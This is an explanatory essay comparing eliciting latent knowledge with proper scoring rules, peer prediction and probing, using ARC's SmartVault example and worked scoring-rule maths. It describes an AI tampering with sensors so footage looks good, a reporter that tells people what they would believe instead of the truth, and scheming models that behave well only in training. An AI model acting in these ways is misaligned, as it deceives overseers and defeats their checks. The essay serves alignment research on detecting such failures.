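# Eliciting latent knowledge compared with proper scoring rules, peer prediction and probing

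## What do scoring rules, peer prediction, probing and eliciting latent knowledge each try to do?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The aim is to train an AI system to report what it has inferred about the world, even where people cannot check the answer. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it to produce its output but the output does not show it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the problem.

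Other fields had long worked on getting information from a source that knows more than the person asking. Statisticians and economists design payments under which people do best by reporting honestly. Proper scoring rules base the payment on the truth, so they require that the truth eventually come out. Peer prediction bases the payment on what other people report, so it can be used when the truth never comes out. Machine-learning researchers train small models called probes to read information out of the internal numbers of larger models. ELK has something in common with all of this work, though it is not obvious how much.

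In all four approaches, a source holds some information, and a designer who knows less than the source wants a report that matches that information. The source may be a meteorologist, a hotel guest or a neural network. The designer either rewards the report or selects the device that produces it, and can use only what the designer can observe, which may be much less than the evidence available to the source.

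In this literature, a signal is a piece of information that someone has privately observed. A belief is the probability she gives to something, based on her signal and what she thought beforehand. The lecture slides *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction* (Witkowski, 2015) use the example of guests at the same hotel. Each guest has a good or bad stay, which is her signal, and forms a belief about how another guest's stay went. The ground truth is the actual state of the world that the question is about, which in this example is the hotel's true quality. A label is the answer that the designer uses to score a report or train a model. Labels are often right, and for most purposes a rain gauge gives one that is as good as the ground truth. But a label can also be wrong, as when a person looks at a convincing fake and writes down "diamond". ELK deals with situations in which people could supply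 no better label than that.

### Where the four approaches come from

Scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to study how different forecasts would affect their score than to study the weather, and so might forecast something other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain, under which a forecaster gains nothing by doing this. The survey *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) cites Brier's paper and later ones, including Savage (1971), for the general theory. In that theory, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the highest payment from reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects less from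 every other report.

Brier could check a forecast by waiting to see whether it rained. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists situations in which waiting does not help. There may be no objective outcome, as with the quality of a product. The outcome may be visible only to some people, as when only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. It may depend on the report, as when a member of an admissions committee with an effective veto can make her low rating of an applicant come true. Or it may be too far in the future to influence the person reporting now.

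In peer prediction, a centre collects ratings and awards points but has no information of its own about what is being rated. It pairs each rater with another, called the reference rater. From the first rater's report, the centre calculates how likely each possible report from the reference rater is, and it scores the first rater by how well that forecast fits the reference rater's actual report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed an earlier version for online shops, in which each buyer's payment depended on how well her report predicted a later buyer's. Both versions need a correlation between what different people observe. Witkowski stresses that the designer must also know how to turn a signal into a belief. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) also rewards reports without an answer key, and Witkowski lists it among the methods that do not require this knowledge.

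Economists call such a set of rules for reporting and payment a mechanism. A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best choice for each person, given stated assumptions. For a scoring rule, these assumptions concern only the forecaster, but for peer prediction they also concern the other raters, because each rater's payment depends on what others report. Miller and colleagues therefore aim for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only her own report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if honesty is best for each rater when the others are honest. The same mechanism may also have equilibria in which raters are dishonest.

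Probing tries to find out what information a neural network's internal activations contain, without paying an informant to report it. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained very simple classifiers to predict a picture's category from the activations at many points in image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Training a probe doesn't change the network. Researchers can train a probe on any property for which they have labels. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models, gives the number of lines in a piece of computer code as an example. A probe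 may succeed because it reads out information already in the activations or because it learns to do the task itself. Experimenters investigate this with control tasks, where the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract a property from a network's layer, which is narrower than whether the layer contains that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by showing the same photograph of a lion as a picture and as the raw digits of the file. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person in the savannah could only use the picture in time to react. A network's early layers are like the digits because they contain whatever the later layers will extract, but in a form that is hard to use.

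ELK also starts from a neural network, but one that may track things for which nobody has reliable labels. Christiano and colleagues describe an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, most of them too complicated for a person to follow, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage may look good either because the diamond is safe or because the actions replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera.

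Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" (their quotation marks) about the tampering, because to forecast correctly what a camera will show after someone has interfered with it, the predictor must take the interference into account somewhere in its calculation. They want to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and train it to answer "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" whenever the diamond has gone. They restrict themselves to plain questions about concrete things. They count an answer as a failure if it is unambiguously wrong even though the model understands the question and has what it needs to answer correctly.

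### What the designer can check

Side by side, the approaches differ most in what the designer gets to see.

| Approach | Who or what holds the information | What the designer can observe | What the designer checks the report against | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rules | A forecaster with a belief about an event | The forecast and, later, the event | The event | The forecaster does best by reporting her belief |
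| Peer prediction | Several people, each with a private signal | Their reports and nothing else | Another person's report | Honest reporting is an equilibrium |
| Probing | The activations of a network | Inputs, activations and a set of labels | Labels for examples outside the probe's training | The probe finds the property because the activations carry it |
| ELK | The predictor | Actions, predicted footage, the predictor's internal state, and human answers in easy cases | Human answers in easy cases | The reporter answers from what the predictor has worked out, in hard cases as well |

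In the ELK row, the last two cells differ because the designer checks the reporter in easy cases but needs it in hard ones. This is a common problem in machine learning, where a model learns from one set of cases, its training distribution, and then has to handle others that may differ. A model generalises if what it learned carries over to the new cases. In the simplest training plan that Christiano and colleagues consider, a weak AI would operate the vault at first. It might try to tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that any observer could tell, so people could label those scenes with confidence. Later a much stronger AI would operate the vault, and people could no longer tell what had happened. The designer has to hope that a reporter trained to answer honestly about clumsy tampering will also answer honestly about tampering that no observer could detect.

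A forecaster under a scoring rule is easier to supervise because, however hard tomorrow's weather is to predict, the forecast can be scored once we know whether it rained. Probing falls between scoring rules and ELK. A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents the number of lines in a program can count the lines in as many new programs as she likes. If she wanted a probe for facts she could not establish herself, she would face the same problem as in ELK, because she could not check the probe on the cases where she wanted to use it.

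### Paying an agent and selecting a function

A scoring rule or a peer-prediction mechanism pays an agent, who has beliefs and preferences and chooses what to report. A probe or a reporter is a function from inputs to answers, which training selects from a very large number of possible functions. The two approaches are easy to confuse because they share their mathematics. Training uses a loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the labels, and Frongillo and Waggoner point out that scoring rules and loss functions are the same object. Reversing the sign of a payment that a forecaster tries to maximise gives a penalty for training to minimise. Training a reporter on a suitable loss can therefore be mistaken for paying it to be honest.

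The analogy hides an important difference. A forecaster already has a belief when she encounters the scoring rule. She compares the possible reports and picks the one she expects to earn the largest reward. Miller and colleagues assume that raters maximize their expected reward, which could be money, a discount, website privileges or prestige. If that assumption holds and the rule is proper, honesty is the forecaster's best choice even on a kind of question she has never seen before, as long as she expects the same rule to apply.

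A reporter, at least in the simple case, has no such choice to make. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gradually adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce the loss on the training cases. Two reporters that give identical answers on all of those cases have the same loss, so the loss does not determine which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues worry about one such pair. The direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the world, while the human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same footage. They argue that it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would produce, and they regard that as reason enough to distrust the training plan.

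Forecasting and ELK also differ in where the information is held. A forecaster both holds the belief and makes the report, so a dishonest report differs from her own belief, and a payment can give her a reason to correct it. In ELK, the predictor holds the information and the reporter produces the answer. A human simulator can answer from the predicted footage alone, without using the predictor's information about the diamond, so "lying" describes it less well than it describes a dishonest forecaster.

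The distinction between an agent and a function is not perfectly sharp. Christiano and colleagues also discuss models that have learned to do their own optimisation and might reason about how to achieve a low loss. Such a model could recognise that a question would never have come up in training and treat it differently, which is closer to how an agent behaves when it knows it isn't being checked. They say they have very little idea how hard ELK would be for these models, and they concentrate on the case without inner optimisation because they expect any solution to build on it. Economists' tools may fit models with inner optimisation better than models without it.

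Readers who know economics or probing may still suspect that ELK is an old problem under a new name. Economists know about informants who tell the boss what the boss wants to hear, and people who train probes know that a probe can score well for the wrong reasons. In ELK, a reporter could pass every available check by reproducing the beliefs of the people who do the checking. Is this another instance of those failures, or is it new to both fields?

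## How can a trained reporter learn to say what humans would believe?

A reporter can become a human simulator, which says what humans would believe, even if training never rewards flattery and every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the SmartVault, whose predictor sees the first part of a video and forecasts the rest. A model trained on people's judgements ranks these forecasts, so a plan that lets a robber leave with the diamond but shows the camera a picture of it can score as well as a plan that stops him.

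More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would be enough against a system that carries out very sophisticated plans. They also want to avoid a situation in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending someone to look inside the vault has the same problem, because a powerful enough system could incapacitate her and write her report itself. So they turn to the predictor's own calculations. They picture the predictor as first working out what is going on and then turning the result into a video. The reporter shares the first step but then answers a question instead of producing a video.

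### Two reporters in a Bayes net

To describe what a reporter could learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a probability model that can be drawn as a diagram. Each node stands for something that can take different values, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some nodes, the net determines the probabilities of all the others, and calculating them is called inference.

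The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. Any tampering that affects the forecast must appear in the inferred probabilities. The person who labels the training cases also has a Bayes net in her head, with different nodes. She sees the actions and the whole video, infers what happened, and answers the question from the relevant nodes.

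Suppose that before watching the video, she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the diamond is in place and the camera is working, a 4.9 per cent chance of an open theft that leaves an empty pedestal on the screen, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a theft hidden by faked footage. She can't follow the actions, so they don't change these probabilities. The video shows the diamond, which rules out the open theft. Given what she knows, she is right to raise her probability that the diamond is there to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001), or about 99.9 per cent.

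The predictor's net may spread the diamond's location across many nodes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a net with a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. It then answers as the labeller would if her net were in that state. If the predictor has inferred a 98 per cent probability of a hidden theft, the direct translator reports a 2 per cent chance that the diamond is still there.

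The only information the human simulator takes from the predictor is the actions, the first part of the video and the forecast for the rest. It makes the inference the labeller would make from these and arrives at 99.9 per cent. It therefore fills in the human net with what she would believe, whereas the direct translator fills it in with what she should believe.

### Why the training data cannot separate them

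Write h(x) for the label that a person gives to training case x, and r(x) for a reporter's answer. Training looks for a reporter with a low average loss:

L(r) = (1/n) × [ℓ(r(x₁), h(x₁)) + … + ℓ(r(xₙ), h(xₙ))]

Here n is the number of cases, and ℓ is the loss on a single case. If people label every case correctly and the predictor also gets every case right, the direct translator's answer always equals h(x). The human simulator's answer also equals h(x), because the simulator reproduces the process that generated the labels. Both reporters therefore have the same loss on every case, and changing ℓ or adding more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them.

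If the direct translator and the human simulator otherwise fit the training labels equally well, a single labelling mistake gives the human simulator the lower loss. Suppose the labeller misses one theft in 10,000 cases and writes that the diamond is there. The direct translator correctly answers that the diamond is gone, so its answer doesn't match the label and its loss rises. The human simulator makes the same mistake as the labeller, so its answers still match every label.

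| Case | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody interferes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a clumsy theft | No | No | No | No |
| Training: a theft that the labeller misses | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Later: a theft that nobody could detect | No | None | No | Yes |

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes the same effect in a language model trained on a list of answers marked right or wrong. If one mark is mistaken, telling the truth no longer fits the whole list, but saying what the labeller believes still does. This only matters for systematic mistakes, which someone who knew the labeller could predict. The human simulator can't predict when she will hit the wrong key at random, so it gains nothing from those errors.

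In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with imperfect labels. The designer could penalise an answer only when people judge it unambiguously worse than some alternative. Another AI system could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. The designer could also look for the few training cases that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and relabel or remove them.

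"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats wrong labels as a lesser obstacle than the tie, because breaking the tie would help with both. If training preferred the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so when the labels contained a small enough number of mistakes. Nobody knows how small that number is, and the standard could be very strict. For example, to collect a billion labels without an error, people would need an error rate of about one in a billion.

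### Trying to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues study the problem through a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder may reply that such a world makes no sense, or that training would still find the good reporter there. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new proposal. An obvious proposal is to find labels that are correct even when the footage would fool an observer.

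The person who planned the tampering could supply the correct labels. A trusted operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result herself. In Astral Codex Ten's version, she steals the diamond, tapes a photo of it over the lens, and marks the result as bad. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong. Christiano and colleagues explain the operator's advantage with an example about software. The camera may have a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if she went looking. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them, while an observer thinks of three others and finds no sign that those were used.

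An observer who had checked all hundred, however, would have found number 9. The breaker therefore describes a reporter that still reasons within the human net, but as thoroughly as it can, considering far more possibilities than a real observer would. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the operator's labels give the direct translator no advantage over this reporter. Their answers differ later, when the SmartVault exploits something missing from the human net, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

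People might close this gap by learning more. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up science, by which they mean any ordinary way of improving one's understanding, from reading a book to running an experiment. Some proposals aim to train such assistants safely by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. These proposals have problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are capable and honest. An operator who has learned about the transistors can then plan attacks that use them and label the results correctly.

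The breaker replies that this approach may be too expensive. Gradient descent keeps a change to the predictor if it improves the forecasts, whether or not anybody could understand it, while science proceeds by changes that people do understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does, which might cost far more to train. They want a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training an AI system, to remove the economic incentive to use a riskier system without it. On that budget, people may never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that reasons within the best net they can understand would then pass every check and still miss some tampering.

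This counterexample is less secure than the one about the operator because it depends on an unproven claim about the relative efficiency of science and gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could undermine it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

If gradient descent does find better models than science, people could try adopting its models. A speculative method called imitative generalisation would search through possible changes to the human net for the one that lets people, with AI assistance, make the best forecasts. People would then use the new net to operate the vault and label what happened. But even if the method worked, the net that forecasts best might contain no node for "diamond" or "robber". Its users could then forecast the video very well without knowing how to answer questions about anything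 else.

### Ontology mismatch

In an ontology mismatch, the predictor models the world using different concepts from the ones people use to ask questions. Christiano and colleagues give a precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has learned these rules and reasons about individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain changes in these totals using objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

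When asked how likely it is that a D is at a certain place, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator converts the cells into totals and calculates what somebody who saw only the totals would conclude. So the direct translator needs a dictionary from objects to patterns of cells, while the human simulator needs the whole human theory of how objects behave. ARC has tried to exploit differences of this kind by penalising a reporter for its complexity or running time.

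Christiano and colleagues don't expect real mismatches to be so tidy. They worry most about models whose workings people would not recognise as concepts, and they think large language models may already do some of their thinking this way. Someone might still be able to learn how such a model corresponds to familiar things by studying it. They compare this to aliens giving a person the program that simulates our universe and a computer to run it on. Discovering the program from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but the correspondence could become obvious after a few years of watching it run.

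"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) aims to find a way to recognise the right correspondence between a model's concepts and human ones for any model, but does not yet have one. Without it, the designer has no data that separates a reporter that says what the model knows from one that says what humans would believe. The report calls the search for this correspondence ontology identification, and leaves open whether it makes up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

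### When a model knows that its answer is wrong

A reporter can give a wrong answer simply because the predictor is wrong, and the breaker gets no credit for that. The breaker has to argue that the model knew better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list features that together strongly suggest it. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the right answer is "no". Applied to this case, their criteria are:

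- The question has a plain meaning, both here and in the training cases, and concerns something outside the model.
- "Yes" and "no" are very different answers.
- Where the diamond is has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model can predict what people would say about diamonds, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out the answer.
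- The best forecast depends on where the diamond is.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks where the diamond is, and the model forecasts better because of it.
- In this particular case, the same feature earns the model a much lower loss than its forecast would have earned if the diamond had still been there.

The last criterion requires a judgement about how the world would have looked otherwise, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" admits to having no way to test any of this in an arbitrary model. People still have to judge whether a model knew something. That is enough for the report's purposes, because it only needs counterexamples in which nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew. By the report's standard, it would be significant progress if proposals improved to the point where people argued about whether a model "really knew".

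Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain questions, whose right answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. They call this restriction narrow elicitation. Suppose an AI system models flu as the work of viruses while the people using it blame miasma, or bad air. It is unclear what would make a statement about miasma true, so a strange answer about miasma doesn't count against a method. Questions about a chair are easier. A model that describes the world as constantly changing fields should still answer that the chair in the room is the same one as a minute ago. But if someone has secretly replaced it with a lookalike, that answer is wrong, even if people could not understand how the replacement was done. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to plain questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. People could use the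 answers to check that they were safe, and leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

### Possible failures and likely failures

A counterexample of this kind shows that a training plan could produce the human simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues find the simplest plan plausible at first sight, because the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate what the predictor has already computed. Real predictors are also unlikely to work purely by inference in a Bayes net. Astral Codex Ten warns that many of ARC's objections to proposed solutions will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre.

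ARC wants a training method that works in the worst case, whatever the model turns out to have learned, because a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues add that it would be odd for a method to succeed with a messy real network and fail with a simple Bayes net, where one can at least describe what an honest reporter would do. Researchers can also work faster with simple cases, because they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to test one experimentally.

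These are good reasons to look for a stronger method, but they don't make the failure more probable. A method that works on real networks also doesn't have to work on simple Bayes nets, since it might rely on structure that only real networks have. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach may completely miss such methods. The game itself also involves judgements of plausibility. Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to prevent it. The human simulator is much more plausible, since it works by reproducing the process that made the labels. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training would produce one.

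### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards the more basic problem of explaining why neural networks behave as they do. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original report, connects the two problems. It uses the vault example to discuss how to distinguish a forecast that the diamond will actually remain from a forecast that it will merely appear to. The hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection is that someone who understood why a model normally does well could notice when it did well on a particular input for the wrong reasons.

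*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly set aside for now. The researcher regards the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, but says ARC has recently spent very little time on it.

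The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of from samples of its behaviour. One of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on a sample of them would. A post on ARC's blog describes theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest its author had seen since 2022. The work follows the rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Trusting a reporter because it did well on easy cases would break this rule. If ARC's methods could be extended to large trained networks, they might reveal a difference between the direct translator and the human simulator that the two reporters' answers in training do not.

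Christiano, ARC's executive director, explains the larger plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC would find explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to define a better loss. The method might reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that they can be found without much more difficulty than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

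Anthropic researchers writing in 2026 also treat ELK as unsolved, including it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. One objection to ARC's new approach, raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue some other aim later. Scheming need not contribute to the model's performance, so an explanation of that performance might leave it out. A commenter who has since returned to ARC replies that most of the critics' questions have much clearer answers in 2026 than they did in 2025, though the answers are not necessarily more comforting.

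## Why does a proper scoring rule need the true outcome?

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report her belief about whatever event decides her payment. For a weather forecaster, that event is rain, or the reading of a trusted gauge. The owner of the SmartVault has no equally reliable way to check on the diamond. If she scores reports against something else, the proof that scoring rules work shows that she is rewarding honest reports about that substitute rather than about the diamond.

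Suppose that an event either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0). The forecaster believes it will happen with probability p, and she reports a probability q. A scoring rule S(q, y) sets her score once y is known. In these terms, a rule is strictly proper if, whatever p is, q = p gives her a higher expected score than any other report. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

- The quadratic rule, which is Brier's score in another form: S(q, y) = 1 − (q − y)²
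- The logarithmic rule: S(q, y) = ln q if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

To prove that the quadratic rule is strictly proper, it is easier to work with the loss (q − y)², which the forecaster wants to keep low. She expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and a loss of q² with probability 1 − p. Her expected loss is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

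The term p(1 − p) comes from her uncertainty about the event, and her report does not affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

Frongillo and Waggoner give a similarly short proof for the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who believes p but reports q expects to score lower by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when q = p. The logarithmic rule is much harsher than the quadratic rule on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens loses 1 under the quadratic rule and an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule.

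Some penalties look sensible but are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the absolute difference between her report q and the outcome y. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she does best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, stress that strictly proper rules also measure accuracy. If the event's actual probability is p\*, a forecaster who reports q has an expected loss of (q − p\*)² + p\*(1 − p\*), so forecasters whose reports are closer to p\* do better on average. A designer can therefore rank forecasters by their average scores without knowing how they made their forecasts.

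### Scoring against a human verdict

Suppose an expert has studied the SmartVault's latest plan and thinks the vault has almost certainly swapped the diamond for a good fake. She gives a probability of 0.02 that the diamond is there and 0.95 that a person who watches the video will say it is there. The designer asks her whether the diamond is there and promises to pay her by the quadratic rule. The designer has no independent way to find out, so the designer scores her answer against that person's verdict.

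In the proof, y now stands for the verdict, so p is 0.95. The expert's expected losses are:

| Report | Loss if the diamond itself decides | Loss if the human verdict decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.9124 |
| 0.95 | 0.8845 | 0.0475 |

The rule works as proved and elicits an honest forecast of the verdict. The designer asked about the diamond, but the wording of the question doesn't affect the payment. Another strictly proper rule would not help. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the expert expects to lose about 3.72 by reporting 0.02 and about 0.20 by reporting 0.95. Raising the stakes would only increase the reward for predicting the verdict.

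In training, too, a model that minimises squared error learns the average label for each input if it is flexible enough to represent that average, as Frongillo and Waggoner explain. If the labels are human verdicts, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this average is the probability that a person would say "yes". The human simulator calculates exactly this probability, so a proper loss gives the direct translator no advantage over it.

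Using a verdict in place of the outcome is often reasonable. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does this for a course in which students review each other's homework. A language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether a proof's base case is correct, and records what the instructor and the student reviewer each said about every point. A proper scoring rule then scores the student's answers against the instructor's, which Wu and Hartline call the "ground truth". A student who notices an error but expects the instructor to miss it would score better by leaving it out. This may not matter much in a course, because the instructor usually knows more than the student. In ELK the source knows more than the judge, and the cases that matter most are those where the source notices something the judge misses.

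Wu and Hartline also found that their scores of the reviews agreed better with students' overall grades than the instructor's scores did. The instructor's reading of a review was therefore an imperfect measure of its quality. They could discover this only because they had the overall grades for comparison.

### Scoring against the camera

The designer could avoid human judgement by scoring forecasts against the camera footage, but this would produce a good forecast of the video without revealing whether the diamond is still there. A proper rule works as well for footage as it does for rain, because the footage always arrives. Training already scores the predictor this way, which is why the predictor takes tampering into account.

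Suppose the expert reports two probabilities: c, that the screen will show a diamond, and d, that the diamond is really there. Only the footage affects her payment. If she believes that the screen will show a diamond with probability 0.97, her expected loss is:

(c − 0.97)² + 0.97 × 0.03

Her best choice for c is 0.97, but d does not appear in the formula, so she could set it to 0.02, 0.97 or a random number without affecting her payment. The rule is strictly proper for forecasts of the footage but only proper for the pair of reports, because honesty about the diamond is one of many equally good choices. The proof of strictness establishes a unique best answer only for questions whose answers affect the score.

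The designer can't work out d from c either. The chance of seeing a diamond would be 0.97 if the diamond were there with probability 0.97 and nobody ever faked the picture. It would also be 0.97 if the diamond were there with probability 0.02 and a fake were on the screen with probability 0.95.

A scoring rule can remain strictly proper when the designer scores only a random sample of answers. Suppose she has a reliable but expensive way to inspect the vault, and she uses it on one night in a hundred, chosen at random after the expert has reported. The expected loss for d is then a hundredth of what it would be with daily inspections, but it is still lowest when d equals the expert's belief. Occasional checks can therefore be enough for an agent who doesn't know when they will come. If the tampering also fools the inspector, however, the inspection produces only another judgment, not the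 true outcome. For a trained reporter, the inspections would also have to include some of the hard cases.

### Correcting for labels that are sometimes wrong

Verdicts can be useful even if they contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring rules use a faulty label to recover the score a forecaster would have received against the truth, provided the designer knows how often the label is wrong. The idea comes from machine-learning research on noisy labels, so a designer could apply the same correction to a reporter's training loss.

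Let z be the label, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Write e₁ for the probability of a "no" label when the truth is yes, and e₀ for the probability of a "yes" label when the truth is no. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p should expect a "yes" label with probability:

m = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀ = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p

An ordinary proper scoring rule, scored against the label, elicits m, the forecaster's probability that the label is positive, instead of p, her probability that the true outcome is positive. For example, suppose the label is wrong with probability e₁ = 0.1 when the outcome is positive and e₀ = 0.2 when it is negative. If her belief p is 0.3, she will report 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The designer could recover p by subtracting e₀ from her report and dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁, since (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.3.

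A surrogate scoring rule puts this adjustment into the score, so that the forecaster can simply report p. The corrected score R(q, z) must equal the true score S(q, y) on average, both when the event happens and when it doesn't:

(1 − e₁)R(q, 1) + e₁R(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

e₀R(q, 1) + (1 − e₀)R(q, 0) = S(q, 0)

To solve for R(q, 1), multiply the upper equation by 1 − e₀ and the lower one by e₁, and subtract. The terms with R(q, 0) cancel. What remains in front of R(q, 1) is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₀e₁, which simplifies to 1 − e₀ − e₁. Solving for R(q, 0) in the same way gives the pair:

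R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

The formulas work for losses as well as scores. In the example, a report of 0.3 has a quadratic loss of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The corrected loss is about 0.547 after a "yes" label and about −0.024 after a "no" label. When the event happens, 90 per cent of the labels are "yes" and 10 per cent are "no", so the corrected loss averages 0.9 × 0.547 − 0.1 × 0.024, or 0.49, the same as the original loss.

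The correction works only if the designer knows the error rates, the rates do not add up to exactly 1, and the label is independent of the forecaster's information once the truth is given. Under the last condition, the forecaster may know a lot about the event but nothing extra about when the label will be wrong. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes both surrogate scoring rules and proxy scoring rules. According to Liu and colleagues, proxy scoring rules differ in that they need a substitute for the truth that is already unbiased.

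### What undetectable tampering does to the correction

On nights when a picture covers the camera lens, the person watching sees the same picture whether the diamond is there or gone. If she says "yes" 95 per cent of the time when the diamond is there, she also says "yes" 95 per cent of the time when it is gone. So e₁ is 0.05 and e₀ is 0.95, and because they add up to 1, the correction would have to divide by zero.

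A different scoring formula would not fix this. The verdict has the same probabilities whether or not the diamond is there, so any score based only on the report and the verdict has the same average in both situations. A score against the truth, however, has to depend on where the diamond is. On these nights m is 0.95 whatever the forecaster believes about the diamond, so her honest forecast of the verdict reveals nothing about that belief.

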